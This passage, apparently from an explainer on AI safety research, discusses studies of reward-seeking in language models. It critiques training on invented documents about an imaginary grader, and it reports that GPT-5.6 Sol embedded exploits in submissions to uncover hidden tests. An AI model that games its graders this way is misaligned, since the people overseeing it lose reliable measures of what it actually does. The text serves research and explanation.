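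Another weakness is how the method implants beliefs. Training on millions of words about an imaginary grader changes the model, and the researchers assume that its other tendencies stay the same. They didn't compare the models before and after on a wide range of unrelated prompts. They also had to adjust the documents and training repeatedly to get reliable results, and the models often failed to recall the information in complicated tasks. If the method found no gap in an unfamiliar model, it could mean that the model wasn't reward-seeking or the documents hadn't worked. The researchers expect that more capable models may recognize the documents as false.

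A model can also probe its grader without such documents. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. This behavior resembles reward-seeking, but it doesn't show whether the model would have acted differently if it had believed the tests rewarded something else.

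Anthropic tried to answer the causal question by changing a network's internal activity instead of its beliefs. Its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the same LessWrong reader quotes at length, describes suppressing the activity associated with awareness of a grader while a model worked on training tasks. The model's reward fell, so the activity had been affecting what it did. But the changes were mostly superficial. For example, the model showed fewer of the habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour. The activity was weaker in ordinary use than in the training tasks where graders were easiest to exploit.
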